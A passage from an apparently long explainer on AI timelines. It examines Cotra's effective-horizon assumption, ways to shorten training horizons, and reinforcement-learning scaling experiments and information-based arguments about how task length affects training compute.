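He also pointed out that a model that learned as efficiently as the best people, while using about as much computation as a brain, would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. A human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP would contain more than 3,000 lifetimes of such learning. This suggests that a model could be transformative without meeting Cotra's first condition.

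An *AI 2027* co-author, also replying to Patel, gave a 50% chance that models would learn continually by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to speed up the inventions needed. *AI 2027* depicts a clumsy early version in which developers fine-tune a model on new data, including records of its own work, every week and eventually every day. If this worked, models would learn on the job through repeated SGD, without needing to be trained on episodes lasting years.

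The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results offer some evidence for both sides. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning and compressed the session. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the second harness. So Patel was right that written notes can lose a lot of what a model has learned, but preserving that information better recovered nearly all of the loss without changing the model's training. However, each game takes a person only minutes, and ARC Prize notes that its rules and goals are fixed and closed-ended, unlike those of the real world. An editor learning Patel's taste over six months has to infer what he wants from scattered reactions, and Patel's preferences may change along the way.

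## How short-horizon training could stand in for long-horizon training

A model might learn to do year-long work without practising on year-long tasks. Cotra listed six ways researchers could shorten the effective horizon, and expected them to work best together.

### Borrowing people's foresight

A person can often see that a step is sensible long before its results arrive. Cotra compares this with small children, who brush their teeth or do their homework to win an adult's immediate approval, even though the adult is thinking of later years. A supervisor could likewise rate each step of a research project as the model takes it, so the model would get feedback within minutes instead of having to finish the project first.

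Imitation has a similar effect. Developers collect records of experts at work and train the model until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from theirs. The experts chose each step with the project's final outcome in mind, so a model that copies their choices picks up some of their foresight. The training program can correct the model at every choice.

Both methods take people's time, and nobody could rate 10^14 data points by hand. Cotra suggests training a smaller model to predict how much people would approve of an action (a reward model), or how far the action departs from what an expert would do. The smaller model can then grade the large one as often as necessary. This helps most if grading takes far fewer parameters than acting. Under her scaling rule, a grading model with 1/1,000 as many parameters needs about 1/250 as many data points.

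Supervisors still have to know which immediate steps lead to good results. They probably do in customer service, but in a new research field there may be nobody who can tell which early experiment will matter, so the model would learn to take steps that merely look good. Records of experts' work can also leave out what matters most. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, noted that most of the reasoning behind a computer program is in some sense visible in the code, whereas a biology paper doesn't contain all the thinking and experimentation that went into it.

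### Building long reasoning out of short steps

People make many long-term decisions by explicit reasoning, which they can break down into short steps. In Cotra's example, an owner decides to sell their company because the offer is good. The offer is good because the company isn't worth much. It isn't worth much because it would need many more users, and the owner has no good ideas for getting them. A model could learn to take steps like these with a training horizon of seconds. Developers could then run it repeatedly to build a long argument or search through many possible plans.

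All this repetition is slow, so the developers train the model to give the final answer directly. The improved model takes better steps, which lead to better final answers, and the developers can repeat the cycle. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, proposed a general version called iterated distillation and amplification. Expert iteration, which its inventors tried on the board game Hex, is essentially the same idea.

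The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its neural network suggests promising moves in each position and estimates the chance of winning. A search program uses the network to explore many continuations and choose a move that is usually better than the network's first suggestion. Training then shifts the network towards the search's choice. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, and the network gets a detailed correction on each of them instead of a single result at the end.

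AlphaZero still has to play its games to the end, because the network learns to estimate the chance of winning from the final results. It also has exact rules for what each move does to the board. Someone searching through research plans has no such rules and may wait years for a result, so mistakes can build up unnoticed. If each step in a chain of 100 is right 99% of the time, and nobody checks for errors, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time.

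The search also uses computation that isn't included in the horizon length. If it runs the network 1,000 times for every decision, cutting the horizon a million-fold reduces compute only about a thousand-fold.

How much this matters depends on how easily the work splits up. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* thought that dividing large software-engineering jobs into fairly short pieces might not slow the work down much. The commenter expected much larger slowdowns from older proposals to split harder problems into much smaller pieces.

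### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

Sometimes the easiest way to do well on short problems also works on long ones. Cotra gave the example of a large model that trains on sums with one digit, then two digits, and so on. She expected it eventually to solve sums much longer than any in its training, because the simplest way to get all the short ones right is to learn the rules of arithmetic.

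A year of research may differ from an afternoon of it in more than length. A programmer who writes confusing code may finish today's task quickly but be slowed down by it six months later. A model trained only on afternoon-long tasks gets no correction for this, because each task ends before the problem appears.

However, Cotra had a general reason to expect some carry-over from short-horizon training to longer tasks. People plan for outcomes more than a generation away, although each round of natural selection lasted about a generation. This weakens the inference from generation length in the previous section.

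### Long-term skills that need few examples

A task can require a long-term skill that is very simple. Cotra imagines a robot that has to learn to control a complicated body. Once it can walk, it may go left or right, and it earns a reward only if it keeps going left for 10,000 steps. Walking is hard to learn, but the robot gets quick feedback on it. Each attempt at learning which way to go takes 10,000 steps, but "keep going left" takes very few parameters to represent, so the robot might need very few of these long attempts.

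The robot would still have to find the answer. If it chose left or right at random on each step, it would almost never go left 10,000 times in a row, so it would have no reward to learn from. A simple skill therefore needs few examples only if the model sometimes succeeds early in training.

Cotra saw OpenAI's Dota model as a real example of short-horizon training standing in for long-horizon training. The model played strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes, in games that she estimated lasted about 20 minutes. According to her, its fast combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. It may have used a smaller share of its parameters for strategy, and so needed fewer long examples than short ones.

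OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a game at about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the model's steps. A model trained with a discount horizon of 180 seconds already played well, but it improved when training continued with longer horizons. Its win rate rose with every increase up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which at 0.133 seconds per step means a horizon of 14 minutes, about a third of a game.

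These figures still support a weaker version of Cotra's point. Developers can teach a model to fight with a short horizon and lengthen the horizon once it plays well, so they need long-horizon training only at the end. Berner and colleagues also trained a second model from scratch. It beat the finished OpenAI Five in over 98% of games before they had fully adjusted its horizon to OpenAI Five's final setting.

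Some of the Dota models' foresight also came from their developers, much as it comes from the adult in the tooth-brushing example. The developers rewarded the models for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and found these extra rewards important for successful training. The order in which characters bought equipment, arguably one of the game's longer-range decisions, followed fixed rules written by people.

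The developers also trained the network on data from unfinished games. The machines running the games sent data to the training program after every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, and the network's own estimate of future reward stood in for the rest of the game. Earlier in the project, the machines had sent only complete games. Some of that data was hours old by the time the training program used it, and it often produced useless or harmful updates.

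All these figures are discount horizons. To find the effective horizon, researchers would have to measure how many examples the model needed, as some later reinforcement-learning experiments did.

### Choosing work with quicker results

Developers could also start with valuable work that comes in short episodes. Cotra's example is a venture capitalist, who studies a new company for hours or days, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next. A model that did this better than people would be worth a lot even if it couldn't maintain business relationships for years. She saw similar episodes in law, consulting, IT, security and medicine, where professionals often have to understand a new problem quickly and give advice. This approach works best if the model complements people, who can keep doing the parts of the job that take years.

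Cotra's remaining suggestion is to stop running the model once it has decided, and run only the environment until the result is known. In the earlier investment example, the venture capitalist's decision takes days, but its result may take ten years.

This saves compute only if the environment takes little compute to run, as Cotra expected. But Berner and colleagues estimate that running the Dota games accounted for about 30% of the cost of training OpenAI Five. Running the model to choose its moves and updating its parameters each accounted for about another 30%. However, OpenAI Five had only 159 million parameters. A transformative model with 3 × 10^14 would be nearly two million times larger, so simulating Dota would take negligible compute by comparison. A realistic simulation of a company or a laboratory could take far more compute than Dota, and no one knows how to build one. Without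 a simulation, developers would have to wait ten real years for results, or use old investment decisions whose results they already know.

### The arithmetic of mixed horizons

Most training would combine short and long tasks. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model has to learn grammar, which it practises in every sentence, and how to keep a character consistent through a novel. Cotra expected models to be best at whatever they practise most, so a language model should make more mistakes in consistency than in grammar.

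To average such a mixture, she counts data points. In the walking example, N data points last one step and M last 10,000 steps, so the effective horizon is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Suppose a short data point takes 1 step and a long one takes 10,000. If 1% of the data points are long, the average is (99 + 10,000) / 100, or about 101 steps. The long data points then account for 99% of the steps, and training takes about a hundred times as much compute as it would with short ones alone. If one data point in 10,000 is long, the average falls to about 2 steps. At one in a million, it is about 1.01, and the long data points add only about 1% to the compute.

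A model can train on many long tasks even if its effective horizon, which is an average, is short. The transformative model in the earlier point calculation needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If one in a million lasted a day and the rest lasted a second, the model would complete 650 million day-long tasks, and its effective horizon would still be about 1.1 seconds.

Cotra was unsure how well this picture describes real training. It is hard to tell what share of a network's capacity goes to strategy rather than reflexes, and the question may not make sense. If the same parameters serve both, training on short tasks also improves performance on long ones, so the network can need fewer long data points than an estimate that treats each skill separately would suggest.

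### How many long examples a model needs

Cotra had heard three broad views about how short-horizon training could stand in for long-horizon training. On one view, almost all the training compute goes to learning to predict what comes next in text or other data. The model builds up useful concepts this way, and then needs very little further training to reach human level at all sorts of tasks. The effective horizon would therefore stay close to that of a language model, however long the final tasks are.

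Another view is that long-horizon learning dominates. A substantial share of the data points, perhaps 1% or 10%, would have to be long tasks, especially ones in which the model learns a complex skill over months or years. If each long task lasts a year, a 10% share makes the average length of all data points more than a month. If the data points are instead split equally among ten lengths, each ten times the one before, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), the average is 3.5 years.

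Cotra took the small size of the human genome as a possible hint that there is relatively little to learn over a period of years. The genome anchor implies a much smaller share of long data points, with only about one in 30,000 having to last five years. If the others were very short, the average data point would last about an hour and a half.

But she also had evidence against this. If the size of the genome determined the cost of learning to learn, developers could have trained a model to pick up new video games for $2 million to $3 million, instead of the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network. By 2020, nobody had managed this despite various attempts.

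The third view is that the number of data points falls steadily as tasks get longer, because skills learned on short tasks help only partly with longer ones. Cotra assumes that a fraction q of the data points have the shortest horizon, a fraction q of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on. With horizons of 10^n seconds, the share of data points at each length is q(1 − q)^n for n = 0 to 9, and the rest goes to the longest horizon. The average horizon is 4.4 years for q = 0.2 and 15 minutes for q = 0.8. The table also includes some values of q between these two and one above 0.8.

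| q | Experience at each length, compared with the next shorter one | Average horizon | Share of all experience in 32-year data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 times as much | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 5 times as much | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.7 | 3 times as much | 7.4 hours | 74% |
| 0.8 | 2 times as much | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | the same | 9 seconds | 11% |

The average is so sensitive to q because the effect of q compounds. Each move to the next length makes a data point ten times longer and multiplies the number of data points by 1 − q, so it multiplies the total experience at that length by 10 × (1 − q). With q = 0.2, this factor is 8, and nine moves increase the experience by a factor of 8^9, or about 134 million. With q = 0.8, the factor is 2, and nine moves increase it by a factor of only 2^9, or 512. The two averages differ by a factor of about 150,000.

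Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the average from Cotra's long range, through the medium range, into the short one. Nobody knows q nearly that precisely. Even at q = 0.8, more than half the experience comes from 32-year data points, although only about one data point in two million is that long. If researchers could do without them, the average would fall by more than half.

Cotra first favoured the view that long-horizon learning dominates, but ended up "very uncertain" which of the three views was closest to the truth. To her, different intuitions about this question also seemed to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

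She gave the medium range more weight than the short one because reaching it would take a smaller reduction. If learning to learn has a default horizon of several months, the shortcuts would have to reduce it by two or three orders of magnitude to reach the medium range, which she found highly plausible, and by five or six to reach the short range. She also expected the shortcuts to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time.

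By 2022 Cotra had moved towards short horizons. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she said she had seen little evidence that training a model to learn complex new skills took less compute than she had thought, but she now doubted that the first transformative model would need this ability. She thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering might be enough, and that coding models with short-horizon training could do it. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of 32 seconds, the midpoint of the short range. This anchor allows for reinforcement learning after pretraining, a combination developers later used, as long as the reinforcement learning needs many orders of magnitude less data than the pretraining.

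## Whether longer horizons cost proportionally more in reinforcement learning

Cotra assumed that if feedback takes twice as long to arrive, a model needs twice as much experience. Researchers can test this in reinforcement learning by lengthening the horizon, keeping the task the same, and measuring how much more experience the model needs.

### Why delay costs data

Suppose a model makes 100 decisions in a game, and the only feedback is whether it won. The simplest reinforcement-learning method, the policy gradient, makes all 100 decisions a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. If the model opens well but loses because of a blunder at move 80, training makes the good opening less likely along with the blunder. Good openings lead to wins more often than bad ones, so training favours them over many games, but a single game gives very little evidence about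 any one move.

The gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is noisy because the credit for each decision also includes the random effects of the other decisions that share its reward. If those effects are independent, their variances add up, so sharing a reward with 100 other decisions adds about 100 times as much variance as sharing it with one. Averaging over n attempts divides the variance by n, so training needs about 100 times as many attempts to estimate the gradient equally well.

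This leads to Cotra's proportional rule if delay causes nearly all the noise. But even a model that gets feedback on every decision learns from a random sample of situations, and it needs many of them.

### The digit-labelling experiment

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, separated the noise that comes from delay from the noise a task has anyway. All three worked at OpenAI. They trained networks of many sizes in three settings:

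- Procgen is a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. They used three of its games, each in an easy and a hard mode, and trained for 200 million steps.
- In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, they trained for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion steps.
- In the digit task, the network sees a random handwritten digit at each step and names it. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training lasted about 34 million steps.

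In the digit task, every reward arrives immediately and depends on a single answer. The researchers created an artificial delay by having the algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well. A reward k steps later counted with a weight of γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, and they set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) for a task horizon of h steps. With h = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992, and an answer gets credit for hundreds of later rewards that it did nothing to earn. (This h is about twice as long as the usual discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ).)

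They showed mathematically that the variance of the gradient should be approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that the task has at any horizon, and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. Both are independent of h, and they are matrices because the gradient has one component for each parameter.

The expression in brackets comes from summing the variance of the later rewards. Because the digits are independent, those rewards are pure noise with respect to the present answer. Each contributes variance in proportion to the square of its weight, so the total is γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which equals γ²/(1 − γ²). Substituting the formula for γ gives (h − 1)²/4h, or (h + 1/h − 2)/4, and the factor of 1/4 is included in Π. The expression is zero at h = 1. As h grows, 1/h becomes negligible and the variance grows linearly with h.

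If the variance doubles, a batch twice as large makes up for it. The number of samples a network needs should therefore also be a constant plus a term proportional to h. To test this, Hilton and his co-authors counted how many digits a network had to be trained on before it labelled 99% of them correctly. The counts followed the predicted line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as h increased. The researchers suspected badly tuned training settings, such as the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).

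An invented example shows how much the constant can matter. Suppose a task needs 100 + h samples, in some convenient unit.

| Task horizon h | Samples needed | Compared with a horizon one-tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% more |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times as many |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times as many |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times as many |

Under Cotra's rule, which corresponds to a constant of zero, every row would need ten times as many samples as the one above it. With a constant of 100, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10 barely increases the number of samples needed, while lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the number nearly tenfold.

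### What the constant does to the forecast

The midpoints of Cotra's short and long ranges are 32 seconds and a year. If a model takes four steps per subjective second, these are 128 steps and about 126 million steps. If the constant equals the data added by a million steps of horizon, the one-year model needs only about 127 times as much data as the 32-second model. If it equals the data added by only 100 steps, the one-year model needs about 550,000 times as much, which is close to Cotra's rule.

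The result could leave the long-horizon estimate almost unchanged or reduce it by several orders of magnitude. If the constant is large, a forecaster who scales up the compute for a short-horizon training run in proportion to the horizon will greatly overestimate the compute for a long-horizon one, because most of the short run's compute would be unrelated to delay. Nobody has measured the constant for anything like a research project. Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether it becomes negligible for any realistic tasks.

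The experiment also covers only part of Cotra's effective horizon, which accounts for sparse and noisy rewards. The digit network gets a reward or a zero at every step, and its answers have no effect on which digit comes next. It never has to explore by trying unfamiliar actions to find out which ones lead to a reward. In a year-long project, most sequences of actions may earn no reward, and an early mistake changes every situation that follows.

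A reader asked Hilton which way the findings should move the long-horizon estimates. He replied that it depended on what the reader had expected, and that someone who had assumed strict proportionality should lower their estimate of the compute required. But he added that the experiment leaves out sparse rewards, which might raise the requirement again. He also thought the results gave some support to the neural network anchors in general, since training requirements in reinforcement learning followed the kind of scaling law that Cotra had assumed.

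The experiment also exaggerated how much delay usually slows learning. The researchers set a second parameter, λ, to 1, so the algorithm judged each answer by the actual later rewards. Developers normally choose a lower value, which replaces part of those rewards with a second network's prediction of them. In the Procgen and Dota runs, λ was 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.999, as in Procgen, the weights on actual later rewards then fade over about 20 steps instead of 1,000, which removes much of the noise. Using predicted rewards also let OpenAI Five learn from unfinished games. This method works only as well as the predictions do, and in an unfamiliar field there may be little to base them on.

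### Differences between games

The other settings show how much data requirements vary between tasks. Game scores are poor for comparing them. In StarPilot, one of the Procgen games, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and his co-authors therefore rated each network by the minimum compute needed to train a network of any size to the same score. By this measure, performance followed a smooth scaling law in network size and number of steps, much as it does for language models.

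However, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1 before a larger network became the better use of compute. Earlier work had found a factor of about 20 between small images and text. A factor of 2,000 is slightly more than the width of one of Cotra's three horizon ranges, so effective horizons could quite plausibly differ between tasks by as much as she supposed.

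But Dota 2 also has an opponent, hidden information and a need for exploration, all of which digit-labelling lacks. The two networks also have different designs, so they do different amounts of computation per parameter. Hilton and colleagues doubted that this difference alone could explain such a large gap, and suggested the horizon as a plausible cause. They speculated that the horizon in this broader sense depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the model is currently learning. It may therefore grow during training, as the model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

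They also measured how the best network size grows with compute. Across their settings, it grew as compute to the power of 0.4 to 0.8, a range that includes the exponent of roughly 0.5 found for language models. In the digit task, a longer horizon mostly raised the compute at which a given size was best, and seemed to leave the exponent unchanged. This supports treating the horizon as a separate multiplier, as Cotra did.

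Cotra's forecast depends heavily on the exponent, though. If the best model size grows as compute to the power a, the data must grow as the number of parameters to the power (1 − a)/a, which corresponds to her α. Her α of 0.8 implies an a of about 0.56. An a of 0.8 would make α only 0.25, and an a of 0.4 would make it 1.5. For a thousand-fold increase in parameters, which is less than the step from GPT-3 to her transformative model, the data would grow about 6-fold if a were 0.8 and 32,000-fold if a were 0.4. The researchers warned against taking their exponents literally, partly because they had not done a separately tuned training run for each compute budget.

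Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the exponent more carefully in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They tuned the training settings at several levels of compute and trained networks of different sizes at each. The exponent was 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a survival game. Their formulas predicted the best network size at ten times the compute to within 31% in StarPilot and 3% in Craftax. These exponents imply an α of about 1.3, though the study measured network size by computation per frame, not by parameter count. They kept the discount factor at 0.999 throughout, so they did not test the effect of the horizon itself.

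Their Craftax runs also give a reason not to expect one scaling law to cover every task. A larger network did better at 10^14 FLOP, a smaller one at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one again at 10^15. Zheng and his co-authors suggest that the networks first learned to fight enemies, then gave up fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward. Since one skill replaced another, extra capacity was of little use for a while, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay with the same compute. The researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for arbitrary environments. A year-long task could easily involve many such changes of skill.

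### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the efficiency of the brain, doubts that the forecast should include the horizon at all. He argues that if the horizon had a real effect, machine-learning researchers would already have noticed it and included it in their scaling laws. He thinks anyone who defends the forecast has to show that the horizon helps explain how existing networks learn.

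Cannell considers two interpretations of the horizon. It might be another name for sparse reward, but he thinks sparse reward holds back neither brains nor advanced networks, because both also learn from much denser signals, such as predictions of what they will see next. Or it might reflect the resources meta-learning requires. In that case, he says, developers can leave meta-learning out and would use it only where it speeds up progress.

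The digit experiment is evidence against the claim that no such effect exists. Language-model research was unlikely to find it, since next-word prediction keeps the horizon at about one token in every run. Reinforcement-learning studies mostly use games whose length is fixed, so any effect of length is hard to separate from the other things that make one game harder than another. Researchers who have studied horizons directly have found large effects. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded actions. Standard algorithms failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded steps and larger networks, and the researchers identified the horizon as the main obstacle.

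These results don't address Cannell's point about dense signals. The digit networks started from random parameters, so the experiment can't show how much a late reward would hinder a model with broad pretraining. His reply about meta-learning is weaker, because it works only if developers can build a transformative model some other way. Cotra's argument for long horizons began from the worry that they might not be able to.

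### When only the task gets longer

Several recent experiments use pretrained language models and lengthen the task itself. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of length. Researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University built sets of tasks with the same decision rules and kind of reasoning, which differed only in how many actions a solution takes. According to LabIndex, a catalogue of AI research, most of the paper's experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and one way of lengthening the task was to leave more cells of a Sudoku puzzle empty.

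Greater length was enough to make training severely unstable. Kim and his co-authors blame exploration as well as credit assignment, and exploration can make the compute required grow much faster than task length. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and earns a reward only when every step is right, it succeeds in 35% of 10-step attempts, about one in 200 50-step attempts, and about one in 38,000 100-step attempts. At that stage of training, the 100-step task needs about 13,000 times as many attempts per success as the 10-step task, and each attempt is ten times as long.

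The effect depends heavily on how good the model already is. At 99% accuracy per step, over a third of the 100-step attempts succeed, so the reward is no longer rare. Teaching the model the individual steps on short tasks first can therefore avoid most of the extra compute, provided longer tasks consist of the same steps.

Kim and colleagues found something like this. When they reduced the number of decisions, training became stable again and the models did better on long tasks. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, they let the model choose larger actions that bundle several steps together, or divided the goal into subgoals. The improvement appeared in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained with shorter horizons could also often solve longer versions without more training, which the researchers call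 horizon generalization. Cotra expected this carry-over in her example of sums with more and more digits.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which learning to reach nearby goals should be enough to reach distant ones. The condition is that the model chooses the same actions when heading for a distant goal as it would when heading for a waypoint along the route. A long maze can satisfy this condition, but a research project often doesn't, because the researcher may not know which intermediate results lead to the answer.

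There is also direct evidence of a limit. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on correct examples of four-step workflows, without reinforcement learning. The model then completed every four-step task, but only 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the failures, because even when given all the earlier steps correctly, the model chose the right action only about half the time in the later part of the 16-step tasks. The longer workflows also had more and larger intermediate results to track, so the experiment doesn't isolate length either.

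*Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied length and complexity separately, using artificial logic problems. One setting controls the depth of the proof the model has to plan, and the other controls how rich the logic is, starting from plain "if-then" rules. The training required grew as a power of the proof's depth, and the exponent increased with the richness of the logic. If the exponent is 1, a proof ten times as deep takes ten times as much training, as in Cotra's rule. If it is 2, the same proof takes a hundred times as much. A single multiplier for length would miss this, because the training an extra step adds depends on the kind of reasoning it requires. Ordering the problems from easy to hard also made training considerably more efficient.

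In many of the newer studies, "horizon" means the largest number of turns a model may take in one attempt. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), models learned to use websites by imitating their own successful attempts. A limit of 20 turns made it harder to tell which actions had helped and slowed learning. The models still ended up better on complicated sites that required exploration, though the limit made little difference on simpler ones. A short limit also reduced the training data, because fewer attempts succeeded.

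*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of 10 to 80 turns per attempt. In AppWorld, one of its test suites, a model operates simulated shopping, payment and e-mail apps and gets a single reward if it completes the task. Counting the best of eight attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on about 17% of tasks with a limit of 10 turns and about 60% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit from 30 to 60 brought no further gain, although training compute kept rising in proportion to the length of the attempts. On BFCL, another test of software tool use, the gains stopped at about 20 turns.

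They then built a controller that adjusts the turn limit during training. It takes the number of turns that 90% of recent successful attempts stay within, adds ten, and gradually moves the limit towards that total. Whether the limit started at 10 or 50 turns, it settled in the range where performance had levelled off. The controller beat the fixed limits of 15 and 50 turns on both test suites and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step on AppWorld.

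A limit on turns is different from the effective horizon, because a model that finishes in 12 turns gets its reward then, whatever the limit. The results do show that the time a task formally allows is a poor predictor of how much compute it takes to train on it. They don't show how that compute would grow if the tasks themselves needed thousands of turns.

Researchers also disagree about how much help models need with long tasks. Many add rewards for intermediate steps, or have the model imitate good examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) argues, from work on AppWorld, that these additions mostly compensate for weak reinforcement learning, and that a reward for the final outcome can be enough. If so, some of the instability in other experiments comes from the algorithms, and better ones could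 reduce it. But AppWorld's tasks take tens of turns, which is far shorter than a year of work.

### How much one reward can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, reached a version of the proportional rule by counting information. His essay for the university's AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how many bits a model can learn from each token it processes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

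In pretraining, identifying the correct next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. As the model improves, it can predict most of this information, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of training. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

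In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt yields at most one bit of information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, so it could learn less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 used around a million output tokens per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. It would then learn less than a millionth of a bit per token, and pretraining would provide over a million times as much information for the same computation.

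An attempt yields at most one bit of information however long it takes, so a task ten times as long requires ten times as much computation for the same information. A model usually gets less than one bit, because an attempt yields the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because failure was already expected. Training on tasks far beyond the model's ability therefore takes a lot of computation, even before accounting for the difficulty of identifying which action earned the reward.

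Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He also notes that scores for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment.

Ord also looked for the effect in published results. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that reinforcement-learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. The online version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also estimates that it has to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data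 on how reinforcement learning scales.

In a discussion with readers, Ord agreed that the information argument could explain only part of this poor scaling. Attempts tend to get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, 100 times as much compute allows only about ten times as many attempts. That would slow progress, but by much less than his estimates from the benchmark data suggest.

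The argument also does not establish how many bits a pretrained model still has to learn. This is Cotra's question about how many long examples a model needs, in different units. If the model needed only 1,000 bits of reward to become good at million-token tasks, it would have to generate at least a billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of Ord's figure for GPT-4's pretraining. If it needed 10 billion bits, it would have to generate at least 10^16 tokens, a thousand times that figure. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in the narrow areas developers train it on, but will improve abilities they weren't targeting much less than pretraining did.

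## What pretraining and later reinforcement learning showed

Since 2020, developers have kept next-word prediction as the base of their models but added training stages in which the learning signal comes later and later. The first of these stages used human ratings of whole replies. In 2024 developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, then extended it to long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. These stages test Cotra's assumption on a much larger scale than the games and puzzles in the previous section, but developers publish far less about them.

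### From single tokens to whole tasks

GPT-3 learned only by predicting the next token, so it continued text and did not reliably follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Developers now call all training after pretraining "post-training". *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI and divides the work into supervised fine-tuning, human feedback, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

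In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good example answers token by token, so it gets a training signal on every token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gets a score only after writing a whole reply. Raters compare several replies to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and reinforcement learning makes replies with high predicted ratings more likely. Raters judge a reply without waiting to see what happens to someone who follows its advice, so developers rely on people's foresight, as Cotra suggested they could.

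Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the model's output, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one or running code against tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made training on such rewards famous. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1 has the model write several answers to each question and then makes the better-than-average ones more likely. It strengthens every token of a good answer, including those in any pointless detours.

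In training on agent tasks, the model also takes actions between the passages it writes. xAI used reinforcement learning to train Grok 4 to run code and browse the web, choosing its own search queries. Developers build artificial environments where models can practise working on websites. For a bank's site, Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, might map out nearly every step a customer could take (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The reward typically depends on whether the model completes the task.

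The table converts tokens into subjective time at three-quarters of a word per token and 3.5 words a second. The lengths are only typical or guessed values.

| Training stage | What the model does before a signal | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Predicts one token | 0.2 seconds |
| Human feedback | Writes a reply, say 300 tokens | 1 minute |
| Problems with checkable answers | Writes a solution, about 10,000 tokens | 36 minutes |
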